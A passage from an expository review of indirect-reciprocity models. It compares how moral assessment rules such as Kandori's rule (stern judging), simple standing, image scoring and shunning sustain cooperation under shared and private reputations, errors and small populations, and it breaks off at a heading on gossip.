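where d is how much more the other person earns. People copy someone who earns the same half the time, and someone who earns one unit more 73% of the time. Less successful action rules can therefore spread by luck, especially when the population is small. Occasionally someone also switches to an action rule at random.

The outcome measure is the cooperation index, the share of all meetings in which the donor helps. Each act of help adds b − c to the total payoff, so the index is also the fraction of the maximum possible total payoff that the population earns.

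### Small communities

The stability proofs assume an infinite population, so their results may not hold in a band of thirty. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, calculated the index for populations of 5 to 130, which includes typical hunter-gatherer communities. They covered all 16 second-order rules, or 10 if two rules that differ only in swapping the labels "good" and "bad" count as one. Donors could be unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, discriminators or "paradoxical discriminators", who help bad people and refuse good ones.

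As in Murase and Hilbe's simulations, new action rules appear so rarely that the population is nearly always uniform. It moves between four states, one for each action rule. The cooperation index is

η = Σ λᵢaᵢ,

where λᵢ is the share of time the population spends in state i and aᵢ is the share of meetings that end in help there. For example, if the population consists of discriminators three quarters of the time and they help in 80% of meetings, and it consists of defectors the rest of the time, the index is 0.6. Simulations with all four action rules present at once gave similar results for a wide range of mutation rates.

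In the main comparison, b = 5 and c = 1, intended help failed 8% of the time, 1% of verdicts were wrong, and people misread labels 1% of the time. Kandori's rule had the highest index at every population size. Simple standing supported a good deal of cooperation but always less than Kandori's rule, though the gap narrowed as the population grew. Shunning did worse than simple standing, and image scoring did worse than shunning except in very small populations. Most of the other rules had an index near zero.

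The formulas in the paper also give the outcome when everyone is a discriminator. The figures below are for a large population.

| Rule | People with a good reputation | Meetings that end in help |
|---|---|---|
| Kandori's rule | 90% | 82% |
| Simple standing | 91% | 83% |
| Image scoring | 16% | 16% |
| Shunning | 9% | 9% |

Discriminators help slightly more under simple standing than under Kandori's rule, so Kandori's rule must lead because the population stays cooperative for longer. Image scoring usually ranks below shunning for a similar reason, since under image scoring the population mostly consists of defectors.

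A population usually becomes uncooperative after unconditional cooperators take over and defectors then replace them. By the paper's formula, a single defector among 49 unconditional cooperators has a 64% chance of taking over, compared with 2% by chance alone. This probability is the same under every assessment rule because neither type uses reputations. But the rule can affect how often unconditional cooperators take over and whether discriminators replace them before defectors do.

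In a large population of discriminators, a rare unconditional cooperator earns about 0.45 less than the others under Kandori's rule, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, but only 0.05 less under simple standing. A discriminator that compares payoffs with the cooperator would copy it 39% of the time under Kandori's rule and 49% under simple standing. Because 49% is nearly even odds, unconditional cooperation can easily spread by chance in a small population under simple standing.

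### The mirror image

In these calculations, Kandori's rule also has the advantage of letting paradoxical discriminators, who help people with bad reputations, cooperate with each other. Suppose everyone uses this strategy and everyone has a bad reputation. Ann helps Bob because his reputation is bad. Under Kandori's rule this gives Ann a bad reputation, so the next donor helps her too. Everybody cooperates because a bad reputation now marks a person as deserving help.

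Santos and colleagues found that under Kandori's rule the population spends about half its time as ordinary discriminators, who help people labelled good and refuse those labelled bad, and the other half as paradoxical discriminators, who do the reverse. Under simple standing, defectors easily replace paradoxical discriminators. Kandori's rule is the only one that supports cooperation whichever way people use the labels, a result Santos and colleagues call remarkable.

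Kandori's rule succeeds with either meaning of the labels, which is an advantage if a community starts with two meaningless marks and has to work out what they mean. It matters less if people already use "good" for those who deserve help, because they are unlikely to try the reverse. Two of the four action rules lead to stable cooperation under Kandori's rule and only one does under simple standing, so part of the gap between the two rules' indices probably comes from including the paradoxical discriminator. The heavier penalty on unconditional cooperators doesn't depend on including it.

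### Errors that help

Some errors increase cooperation under simple standing. In a population of discriminators and unconditional cooperators who made no mistakes, everyone would have a good reputation, so both types would act alike and earn the same. Failed attempts to help and wrong verdicts give some people bad reputations, and discriminators then save c by refusing to help them. This small saving helps keep unconditional cooperators rare.

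Under shunning, wrong verdicts also increase cooperation, but failed attempts to help reduce it. Misreading labels reduces cooperation under all four rules. Kandori's rule produces more cooperation than the other rules as each error rate varies.

Simple standing therefore catches up with Kandori's rule in large populations partly because help fails as often as 8% of the time. When either failed help or wrong verdicts are rare, only Kandori's rule supports cooperation in large populations. In the stability calculations, by contrast, an infinite population of discriminators can resist unconditional cooperators under simple standing even when errors are rare.

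### Remembering the recipient's past

A rule that does well against four action rules might fail against a larger set. In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) tested this by adding a fourth piece of information, the recipient's previous reputation. An observer can then tell someone who has just become bad from someone who was already bad. With 16 cases to judge, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 fourth-order assessment rules, including all the simpler ones. A donor can face eight situations, which allows 2⁸ = 256 action rules.

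Each simulation followed 50 people who started with random action rules and random reputations. Again b = 5 and c = 1, but now all three error rates were 1%. Whenever somebody considered copying another person, the simulation compared their average payoffs over 100 games. The person had a 2% chance of instead switching to one of the 256 action rules at random. The main results come from 15 runs of 15,000 generations for each assessment rule.

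About 130 of the rules, or 0.2%, had a cooperation index above 90%. This threshold is high, because even a population made up only of discriminators would help in only about 94% of meetings under Kandori's rule at these error rates. When assessment rules and action rules could use only third-order information, about 2% of the 256 assessment rules exceeded 90%.

Cooperation under Kandori's rule stayed above 90% when all 256 action rules were available. Simple standing, which had supported cooperation with the smaller set of action rules, no longer did. The results were much the same with other population sizes, benefits and error rates, with mutations that changed only one part of an action rule, and with the donor's previous reputation in place of the recipient's.

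Simple standing was already vulnerable at these error rates. In a large population of discriminators, a rare unconditional cooperator would earn about 0.01 more than they do, because she never refuses a good person by misreading his label. Under Kandori's rule, she would earn 0.18 less than they do. The larger set also includes people who are generous only in some situations, such as those who help a bad person who used to be good. They keep their good reputations under simple standing, which presumably gives excessive generosity more ways to spread.

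### What the successful rules share

Santos and colleagues looked for verdicts that the successful fourth-order rules have in common. They call a recipient "enduring good" or "enduring bad" if his present and previous labels are the same. The shared pattern is:

- A donor who helps an enduring good person becomes good, and one who refuses him becomes bad.
- A good donor who refuses an enduring bad person stays good, and one who helps him becomes bad.

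Simple standing breaks the last part, since a donor who helps an enduring bad person keeps her good reputation.

The pattern requires good donors to refuse help to people who have been bad twice in a row ("enduring bad"), and these are mostly habitual refusers. Under Kandori's rule and with the study's error rates, a discriminator in a large population of discriminators is enduring bad only about 0.15% of the time, because she becomes bad by accident and usually recovers at her next turn as donor. A rare defector in the same population would be enduring bad about 89% of the time.

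The pattern fixes 6 of the 16 verdicts, so 1,024 fourth-order rules fit it. Only about 130 rules exceed 90% cooperation, so at most about one in eight of the rules that fit the pattern can do so. The pattern is common among successful rules, but fitting it is far from enough to make a rule succeed.

Far fewer rules fit the pattern when observers know less. A third-order rule has to treat someone who has just become bad the same as someone who has long been bad, and only four such rules fit: L2, L5, Kandori's rule and L8. All four belong to the leading eight, and they supported the most cooperation in the larger test. L7 is not among them, although it has an advantage in getting started among defectors. A second-order rule must also ignore the donor's past, and only Kandori's rule fits the pattern under that restriction.

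### Counting the terms in a rule

People may struggle to follow a complicated rule, so Santos and colleagues also measured complexity. They wrote each rule as the shortest list of conditions under which a donor is good, with "or" between the alternatives and only "and" and "not" within each one. The rule's complexity is the number of terms in the list, including repeats. "Not" doesn't add to the count, so "the recipient is good" and "the recipient is bad" each count as one term.

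| Rule | The donor is good if | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | she helped | 1 |
| Simple standing | she helped, or the recipient is bad | 2 |
| Standing (L1) | she helped, or she was good and the recipient is bad | 3 |
| Kandori's rule | she helped and the recipient is good, or she refused and the recipient is bad | 4 |
| Judging (L8) | she helped and the recipient is good, or she was good, she refused and the recipient is bad | 5 |

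Simple standing needs only two terms because only one case makes a donor bad. Under Kandori's rule, the verdicts on helping and refusing both depend on the recipient's reputation, so neither the donor's action nor that reputation is enough to determine the verdict alone. Fourth-order rules can need as many as 32 terms.

Kandori's rule is the simplest rule that reaches the highest levels of cooperation. It needs four terms, and more complex rules do no better. Of the three other third-order rules that fit the pattern, L8 needs five terms, L5 six and L2 seven.

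The exact number depends on the language used to write the rule. If "matches" were allowed as well as "and", "or" and "not", Kandori's rule would be much shorter: a donor is good if her decision matches the recipient's label. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of writing a rule can shorten it, and they treat their count as an upper bound. Psychologists have used the same measure to study how hard concepts are for people to learn, but experiments would be needed to show whether people find Kandori's rule easy to apply.

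A complicated assessment rule might still allow simple behaviour, so the study also measured the complexity of action rules. Unconditional cooperators and defectors need no terms. A discriminator needs one, "the recipient is good", and someone who helps only people whose good reputation has lasted needs two. The average complexity of the action rules people used was low under both Kandori's rule and judging, although cooperation was high.

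In a further test, each person lost 0.1 for every term in their action rule, a tenth of the cost of helping. This favours unconditional cooperators, who lose nothing. Kandori's rule still supported high cooperation, but the rules that need fourth-order information no longer did. This may be because unconditional cooperators fall further behind discriminators under Kandori's rule. If the charge applies once per pair of turns, it reduces their shortfall under Kandori's rule from 0.18 to about 0.08, but puts them clearly ahead of discriminators under simple standing.

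Santos and colleagues conclude that simple moral principles can sustain cooperation even in complex environments. They connect the rule's simplicity with infants' preference for characters who harm those who hindered others. The conclusion is well supported for the simulated environment, since they searched every rule up to fourth order.

### One record and one rule

All of these results assume that everyone consults the same record. People sometimes misread it, but they never disagree about Ann for long. Extra information about the past would therefore correct little, which may be one reason the more complex rules gain nothing from it.

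*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* describes a broad consensus that Kandori's rule promotes the most cooperation of any second-order rule, followed closely by simple standing, while shunning and image scoring generally can't support more than 50% cooperation. The paper notes that this consensus comes from models with public reputations.

The assessment rules also never compete with each other. A population that starts with simple standing keeps it, however little its members cooperate, and nobody can switch to Kandori's rule and earn more or less by doing so. The index measures what a whole community would gain from a rule, which is useful to someone designing a rating system, but it can't show that individuals would adopt that rule.

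### Groups and learning agents

Two papers from 2026 keep the assessment rule fixed but change the game or the way people adapt, and a third extends the theory to groups. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three in which each member can contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and all three share it equally. Reputations are public and the population is infinite.

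A search of 262,144 combinations of assessment rule and action rule found 128 that keep cooperation high and stable even when the pool grows by only 10%. Under all 128, people contribute if both partners are good, and a good person withholds if exactly one partner is bad. The combinations differ in how they judge someone who contributes despite a bad partner. Kandori's rule penalizes this and simple standing doesn't, but both have a natural extension among the 128, so the penalty isn't needed for stability, just as in the two-person game.

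In twelve of the 128 combinations, almost everyone ends up bad if too few people start out good. In all twelve, a bad person whose partners are both bad stays bad whatever she does. Under the extension of Kandori's rule, she can become good by withholding help.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents learn how to act instead of copying one another. When they nearly always know each other's reputations, all of the leading eight, including Kandori's rule, can sustain cooperation if the weight on future payoffs exceeds c/b. This is essentially the condition for one period of punishment in Kandori's 1992 scheme.

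*The Reciprocity Gradient* puts a single learning program among opponents who always follow a version of Kandori's rule. Donors can give any amount between nothing and everything, with b = 10 and c = 1. The program has to learn that its treatment of one opponent affects its reputation and therefore how much others give it later. Its learning method traces this effect step by step through the opponents' responses.

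When the program could access its two opponents' decision rules directly, it learned in all five runs to give generously to people with high reputations and little to those with low ones. It earned 72% of the payoff from full cooperation. When it had to infer the opponents' rules from their behaviour, it learned to discriminate in seven of ten runs. Three standard learning methods treated everyone alike and earned less than half of the full-cooperation payoff.

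In populations of 5 to 30, the program earned 93–95% of the full-cooperation payoff, but it did so by giving to nearly everyone. Most people had good reputations, so it rarely met anyone it should have refused. It was still penalized for helping people with bad reputations, but this happened too seldom for it to learn to refuse them.

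## Models in which observers disagree

In the ring simulations and in those of Murase and Hilbe, cooperation under Kandori's rule mostly failed when observers judged separately, because a single disagreement can spread from person to person.

### The image matrix

Theorists record private opinions in an image matrix, a table with a row for each observer and a column for each person judged. The entry βᵢⱼ is 1 if person i considers person j good and 0 if i considers j bad. A population of 100 has 9,900 opinions of other people, compared with 100 labels when reputations are public. If everyone agrees, each column contains only 1s or only 0s.

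When a donor acts, only people who saw the act update their entries in the donor's column, and no other column changes. Disagreement can therefore begin in two ways. First, Bob may try to help somebody good and fail. Carl sees this and now considers Bob bad, while Dora doesn't see it and still considers him good. Second, Bob may help as he should and both may see it, but Carl mistakenly labels him bad. In both cases, Carl's entry for Bob is 0 and Dora's is 1.

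### How a disagreement spreads

Ann now meets Bob while Carl and Dora watch. Both observers use the same rule, see the same act and make no further mistakes. The table shows what each concludes about Ann.

| Rule | Ann helps Bob: Carl / Dora | Ann refuses Bob: Carl / Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Kandori's rule | bad / good | good / bad |
| Simple standing | good / good | good / bad |
| Image scoring | good / good | bad / bad |
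| Shunning | bad / good | bad / bad |

Under Kandori's rule, Carl and Dora disagree about whether Ann is good, whatever she does. Under simple standing, they agree if she helps, which she usually does because most people under that rule consider most others good.

The disagreement then affects how people treat one another. If Ann helps Bob, Carl considers her bad and refuses to help her. Dora considers Ann good, so she considers Carl bad, although he did what the rule requires given his opinion of Ann.

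Bob is a recipient once, on average, between his turns as donor. Under Kandori's rule, Carl and Dora's disagreement about him therefore leads them to disagree about one other person, on average, before he acts again. His next act can settle their disagreement about him if they agree about the person he meets. New disagreements therefore roughly replace the ones that are settled, and each new mistake adds more.

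A short calculation shows where this leads. Let D be the share of people about whom two observers disagree, and suppose both see every meeting. Each verdict is wrong with probability μ, so the chance that exactly one of them errs is s = 2μ(1 − μ). They end up disagreeing about a donor if they disagreed about the recipient and didn't make exactly one error between them, or if they agreed about the recipient and did. So after everyone has acted once more as donor, the share becomes

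D(1 − s) + (1 − D)s.

D stays constant only at one half, where the two observers agree no more often than two coin tosses would. Each round of turns multiplies the gap between D and one half by (1 − 2μ)². With μ = 0.01, two observers who start in complete agreement disagree on a quarter of the population after about 17 turns each, and on about 43% after 50.

### Why half of all opinions end up good

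Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, simulated 100 people who all used Kandori's rule and began with good opinions of one another. On average, 99% of the population saw each meeting, and 1% of verdicts were wrong. They drew the image matrix as a grid, with white dots for good opinions and black dots for bad ones. After 50 meetings, the grid had clear stripes because nearly everyone held the same opinion of each person. After 5,000 meetings, or 50 turns per person as donor, the stripes had disappeared and the grid looked random. In the long run, half of the dots were white and half were black.

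The result is easiest to derive if very few people see each meeting. A donor's opinion of the recipient is then independent of an observer's opinion. Let r be the share of all opinions that are good, and ignore errors for now. The observer approves of the donor if both consider the recipient good, in which case the donor helps, or if both consider the recipient bad, in which case the donor refuses. In equilibrium,

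r = r² + (1 − r)²,

which has the solutions r = 1 and r = ½. Universal approval is unstable, however. If 90% of opinions are good, the right side is 0.81 + 0.01, so the next set of verdicts is only 82% good. The following sets are about 70%, 58% and 51% good. If help sometimes fails or some verdicts are wrong, r = 1 stops being a solution at all, and only one half remains.

When many people see each meeting, their opinions are correlated, which makes the calculation harder. The share of good opinions depends on how often two people both approve of a third, which seems to depend on how often three people approve of a fourth, and so on. Uchida and Sasaki found that the terms involving three people's opinions cancel out under Kandori's rule. This left two equations in two unknowns, and the only possible share of good opinions is again exactly one half.

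The result holds whenever people miss some meetings or misjudge some. If everyone sees every meeting and judges it correctly, the good share is instead 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the probability that help fails, as in the proofs for shared reputations. Missed meetings would also do no harm if nobody ever made a mistake of any kind, because everyone who started out good would stay good, but Uchida and Sasaki assume that help sometimes fails.

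They attribute the collapse to the rule's inability to repair disagreements, and write that two observers who disagree about a player will keep disagreeing whatever he does and whomever he meets. That is slightly too strong, since the observers can agree about him again after he meets someone they agree about. But nothing in the rule makes disagreements disappear faster than they spread.

The error rate affects how long the collapse takes but not the final share. At the low error rate in the tribal simulations of Pacheco and colleagues, two observers who judged separately would have needed about 170 turns each as donor to disagree about a quarter of the tribe, but members had only about 31 turns per generation. A community that replaces its members or settles its disagreements often enough might never get close to one half.

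### Why refusing then pays

Once opinions are random, a person's reputation no longer depends on what they do. Half of the observers think the recipient is good and half think he is bad, so half will approve of Ann whether she helps or refuses. She will therefore receive help half the time either way, and helping only lowers her payoff by c.

The table gives each type's average payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient in a population that uses Kandori's rule, with b = 5 and c = 1. The figures for shared opinions come from the formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues, with 1% of verdicts wrong.

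| | Shared opinions | Private opinions, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 3.96 | 2.0 |
| Unconditional defector | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.90 | 1.5 |

With private opinions, a discriminator earns (b − c)/2 and a defector earns b/2. The defector earns c/2 more however large b is, so making help more valuable doesn't protect the population from defectors.

### The leading eight with private opinions

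*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the other members of the leading eight have the same problem. In its main simulations, each person has a 90% chance of seeing a meeting and a 5% chance of misperceiving the donor's act. Under Kandori's rule, mistaking help for refusal, or refusal for help, always reverses the verdict, so this error has the same effect as a wrong verdict.

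The study began with a fixed population of 30 people using one of the eight rules, 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 unconditional defectors. After two million meetings, users of Kandori's rule had random opinions of everyone, including the defectors. Users of L8 considered everyone bad. Under the other six rules, people could still tell defectors from those who helped. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives these details.

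Another test started with one disagreement, in which one person considered another bad, and allowed no more errors. Only four of the eight rules were certain to restore full agreement. Under four of the rules, a large population typically recovered without anyone else refusing to help. Under Kandori's rule and L8, the disagreement led to one further refusal on average.

Disagreements can also become permanent when they split a population into two camps, each of which considers its own members good and the other camp's members bad. Suppose one member of camp A helps another under Kandori's rule. Camp A approves, but camp B considers the recipient bad and so considers the donor bad. If the donor instead refuses to help someone from camp B, camp A still approves and camp B still disapproves. Both actions therefore confirm each camp's existing opinions. Simple standing ends the split, because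 camp B approves of anyone who helps, including members of camp A who help each other.

Hilbe and colleagues then let people copy more successful strategies. Each simulation had 50 people, with b = 5 and c = 1. People could use one of the leading eight strategies, always cooperate, or always defect. Again, the population usually contained only one strategy at a time.

| Rule available | Outcome |
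|---|---|
| L2 | in use more than half the time |
| L1 | in use 30% of the time |
| L7 (staying) | in use 24% of the time |
| L3 (simple standing), L4, L5, Kandori's rule | defectors predominate |
| L8 | coexists with defectors, with no cooperation |

Even with L1, L2 or L7 available, people typically helped in less than 70% of meetings. With any of the other five rules, cooperation stayed low across the range of benefits, error rates and observation rates studied. When mutation was more frequent, users of L1, L2 or L7 could coexist with unconditional cooperators and sustain cooperation much of the time.

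Simple standing, L4, L5 and Kandori's rule fail in this test partly because observers disagree and partly because all four rules let defectors earn good reputations by refusing to help one another. Disagreement alone is enough to make Kandori's rule fail, because even rare errors reduce cooperation when everyone uses the rule and there are no defectors.

L2 is less secure than its large share suggests. It resists defectors when b is above about 1.5 and unconditional cooperators when b is below about 5. Between these values it resists both, but another rule can still invade. That rule differs from L2 only in that a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes bad. Testing a rule only against unconditional cooperators and defectors can therefore make it look more stable than it is.

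### How many people consider you good

Simulations show outcomes only for the parameter values tested. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, calculated the outcome without tracking every entry of the image matrix. They describe each person by their "goodness", the share of the population that considers them good, and work out how goodness is distributed across a large population.

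The method shows clearly why Kandori's rule fails. Suppose everyone sees every meeting, and a donor helps someone whose goodness is p. People who consider the recipient good approve, unless they make an error, and the others approve only by error. The donor's new goodness is therefore

(1 − μ)p + μ(1 − p) = μ + (1 − 2μ)p.

If the donor refuses, the new goodness is 1 minus this amount. Either way, it is closer to one half than the recipient's goodness was. For example, with 10% of verdicts wrong:

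| Donor's act | Donor's goodness under Kandori's rule | Donor's goodness under simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone 90% consider good | 82% | 90% |
| Refuses someone 90% consider good | 18% | 18% |
| Helps someone 18% consider good | 24% | 90% |
| Refuses someone 18% consider good | 76% | 76% |

Someone who helps the donor with 82% goodness ends up with 76%, and someone who helps that person ends up with 70%. Opinion becomes more evenly divided with each step until everyone, including defectors, has 50% goodness. Under simple standing, helping always restores a donor's goodness to 90%, no matter how divided opinion is about the recipient.

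Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, used the method to test all 16 second-order rules against one another. Everyone helps the people they consider good and refuses the rest, so the rules differ only in whom they consider good. One rule considers everyone good and another considers everyone bad, which produces near-unconditional cooperators and defectors. Only three rules can resist all the others:

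| Rule | Values of b/c at which it is stable, with 10% of verdicts wrong | What invades below this range | What invades above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 1.92 to 4.38 | image scoring | considering everyone good |
| Shunning | 5.96 to 6.43 | considering everyone bad | image scoring |
| Considering everyone bad | all | – | – |

Simple standing is stable over a wider range when errors are rarer, and under it people help in about 98% of meetings if 1% of verdicts are wrong. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range and produces very little help when errors are rare. Kandori's rule is not stable at any benefit or error rate.

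The calculations also show that, at an error rate of 10%, people who consider everyone bad and users of shunning can always invade a population that uses Kandori's rule, but users of simple standing never can. Everyone in such a population receives help half the time, so the only way to earn more is to help less. Users of simple standing consider more than half of the population good, so they help more than the others and earn less. A community in which Kandori's rule has broken down therefore cannot switch directly to simple standing through individuals imitating one another, although everyone would be better off if they all switched.

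### Strict with some donors, lenient with others

Kandori's rule is one of four in the leading eight that condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) examined whether this condemnation always does harm. Because some of the eight rules take the donor's own reputation into account, the researchers extended the method to also record people's opinions of themselves. They tested each rule against unconditional cooperators and defectors.

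| Rules | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Cooperation when wrong verdicts are rare | When stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | good | depends on the rule | almost full | b/c between 1 and 2 |
| L2, L5 | bad | good | about 80% | wider range of b/c |
| L6 (Kandori's rule) | bad | bad | one half | never |
| L8 | bad | bad | below one half | only at very high b/c |

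The range of 1 to 2 applies in the limit of rare wrong verdicts, with no failed help, and comes from comparing a resident with an unconditional cooperator. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, a resident has a good reputation with about 1 − 2μ of the population and helps equally often. An unconditional cooperator always helps, so only direct errors harm her reputation, and about 1 − μ of the population sees her as good. Compared with a resident, she gains μb in extra help and loses 2μc by helping more, so she does better if b > 2c.

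In the earlier paper, simple standing remained stable well above b = 2c. The most generous invaders in that model aim to rate everyone as good, but they sometimes rate someone as bad by mistake and refuse to help that person. They therefore lose some of the goodwill that a true unconditional cooperator keeps.

Under L2 and L5, observers condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient. This exposes unconditional cooperators even when opinions are private, as it does under shared reputations, so these rules are stable over a wider range. It also spreads disagreement, so they produce less cooperation than the first group in the table. The spread is limited, however, because a bad donor can become good in everyone's opinion by helping anybody. If Carl and Dora both consider Ann bad and she helps Bob, they both then consider her good, even if they disagree about Bob.

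L5 differs from Kandori's rule only in that verdict on bad donors. That change raises cooperation from 50% to about 80%, so Kandori's rule does poorly because helping never settles a disagreement, whatever the donor's reputation. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which measures reputation on a continuous scale, also finds that the verdict on a good donor who helps a bad recipient is the main factor in how quickly each of the eight rules recovers from a disagreement.

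Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's results for simple standing look more favourable than those of Hilbe and colleagues, in whose simulations it hardly ever evolved. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to the type of test. They calculated stability in a very large population, whereas Hilbe and colleagues simulated how often each strategy takes over a small one. The choice of b = 5 and c = 1 in the main simulations also matters, because it puts b/c well above the limit beyond which unconditional cooperators can invade simple standing. Kandori's rule fails under both approaches.

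### When moral rules themselves compete

Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, tested a larger set of rules against one another, including those that consider the donor's past. After removing duplicates that differ only in swapping the labels "good" and "bad", they had 258 strategies. The population in their model is infinite, but only a few people see each meeting.

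Without errors, 15 cooperative rules resisted every alternative for at least some values of b/c, whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions were good at the start. Under all 15, a good donor who helps is still considered good, whoever the recipient is. This excludes Kandori's rule, under which the share of good opinions moves to one half from any of those starting points. Four of the rules, including simple standing, L1 and L4, are stable whenever b is larger than c. Seven more are stable only if b is at least twice c, because their users consider defectors good half the time. For the remaining four, the required benefit depends on how many opinions are good at the start.

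With errors, none of the 15 remained stable, and only unconditional defection did. Perret and colleagues explain that errors reduce cooperation among users of the same rule and can lead them to help newcomers more than one another. They add that their test is strict, since even a tiny payoff advantage counts as a successful invasion, and that a rule could still be common in a population where chance plays a part.

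The assumption that few people see each meeting probably explains why simple standing does worse here than in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's calculations. If Ann and the observers formed their opinions of Bob from different events, her opinion is no guide to theirs. Helping him then improves her reputation by the same amount, on average, whether she considers him good or bad. Under a rule that ignores the donor's past, she therefore does best either by helping everyone or by helping no one, as under image scoring with shared reputations. Discriminating benefits a donor only if her opinion of the recipient is some guide to others' opinions. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, everyone sees every meeting, so people's opinions remain closely related under simple standing.

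### Whether generosity helps

In repeated games between two people, occasional forgiveness stops one mistake from causing an endless series of refusals. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of forgiveness with the leading eight. Under assessment generosity, an observer sometimes considers a person good when the rule is to consider them bad. Under action generosity, a donor sometimes helps when the rule is to refuse. The other conditions were the same as in the 2018 simulations.

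Neither kind of generosity, nor any combination of the two, allowed Kandori's rule, L3, L4, L5 or L8 to evolve. L1 and L2 did best without generosity. Only L7 benefited, as a moderate amount of action generosity raised its share of the time from 24.3% to 27.4%.

Assessment generosity backfires because each observer forgives privately. If Carl forgives Bob and Dora doesn't, they newly disagree about him, just as if one of them had made a mistake. The study measured this effect in a population with equal numbers of L1 users, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, and 5% perception errors. L1 users considered one another bad 11.6% of the time without generosity and 12.5% when they forgave 5% of bad verdicts. Forgiving also raised how often they considered defectors good, from 7.5% to 13.9% of the time.

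Action generosity doesn't create disagreements in the same way, because everyone who sees the meeting sees the same act of help. In the same population, it slightly reduced the share of L1 users who considered one another bad, to 10.9%, but defectors also received help. Under Kandori's rule, generosity also damages the donor's reputation, because observers who agree that the recipient is bad will consider her bad for helping him.

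The simple case with few observers shows why forgiving verdicts can't rescue Kandori's rule. Suppose observers overlook a share g of bad verdicts, with g below one half, and other errors are very rare. An opinion is then bad only if donor and observer disagree about the recipient and the observer doesn't forgive, so

1 − r = (1 − g) · 2r(1 − r), which gives r = 1/(2(1 − g)).

If observers forgive 5% of bad verdicts, about 53% of opinions are good. Helping is then slightly more likely to earn approval than refusing, because slightly more than half of the observers consider any given recipient good. The difference is exactly g, the fraction of bad verdicts forgiven, so helping is worth gb to the donor. This value is the same whether the recipient is good or bad, so no amount of forgiveness gives donors a reason to discriminate. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping leaves donors better off only if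 observers forgive more than a fifth of bad verdicts, and donors then do best by helping everyone.

More detailed reputations work better than random forgiveness. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, people give each other numerical scores and consider someone good if the score is above a threshold, so one mistaken judgment rarely changes an opinion. According to Schmid's thesis, this allows four of the leading eight to evolve and sustain high cooperation despite considerable noise. Schmid concludes that a successful rule must not make it too easy for bad people to regain a good name, and Kandori's rule is a poor candidate by that standard.

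All of these models assume that people never discuss their opinions. Schmid and colleagues think that assuming completely private opinions is just as extreme as assuming completely public reputations. They expect real communities to fall in between, because gossip settles some disagreements.

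## Models in which gossip and groups restore agreement

People gossip, belong to groups that share opinions, and remember more than one thing about each other, all of which could bring their private opinions closer together. Theorists have recently worked out how much agreement Kandori's rule requires and which of these behaviors can produce it.

### How much agreement is enough

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, reduced the problem to a measure of how closely opinions match. Suppose Ann considers Bob good, and let *a* be the probability that a randomly chosen observer does too. Then *a* is 1 if reputations are public, and equals the share of all opinions that are good if opinions are independent.

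Under Kandori's rule, helping Bob raises Ann's chance of Carl's approval by 1 − 2μ if Carl considers Bob good, and lowers it by the same amount if he doesn't. A good reputation is worth b to her, so helping pays when

(1 − 2μ)(2a − 1)b > c.

This is the condition for shared reputations if a is 1, but no benefit is large enough to satisfy it if a is one half. Under simple standing, observers who consider Bob bad approve of Ann whatever she does, so they don't count against her. The condition is then only (1 − 2μ)ab > c.

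Ann must also do better by refusing people she considers bad than by helping them. Under Kandori's rule this adds no requirement, because at most half of the observers will consider such a person good. Under simple standing it is hard to satisfy. Most people have good reputations, so others often think well of someone Ann considers bad, and they approve when she helps him. Unless people agree almost perfectly, she does better by helping everyone.

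The table gives the lowest value of a at which discriminators are stable, from Murase and Hilbe's formulas with 2% of verdicts wrong.

| b/c | Kandori's rule | Simple standing, against defectors | Simple standing, against unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85% | 69% | 96% |
| 2 | 76% | 52% | 98% |
| 3 | 67% | 35% | 99% |
| 5 | 60% | 21% | 99.5% |

Kandori's rule therefore needs more agreement than simple standing does to keep defectors out, but much less to keep unconditional cooperators out. Defectors are the more serious threat, because under simple standing discriminators and unconditional cooperators can often coexist and keep helping nearly everyone. Murase and Hilbe point out, however, that nobody knows whether such a mixture can withstand a wider range of strategies.

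The two rules also produce different amounts of agreement from the same information. If each observer judges from a different meeting, opinions are independent, but about 88% of them are still good under simple standing, which is enough to resist defectors whenever b is more than about 1.2 times c. If everyone watches every meeting, a rises to about 98% under simple standing but stays at 50% under Kandori's rule. Kandori's rule therefore needs something besides shared observation to bring opinions together.

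Other rules also need some source of agreement. Murase and Hilbe proved that when opinions are independent, no cooperative second-order rule is evolutionarily stable. To Carl, Ann looks like someone who helps at random, because her decisions to help or refuse are unrelated to his opinions. Someone who actually helps at random, as often as Ann does, will do equally well and can spread by drift.

### Gossip

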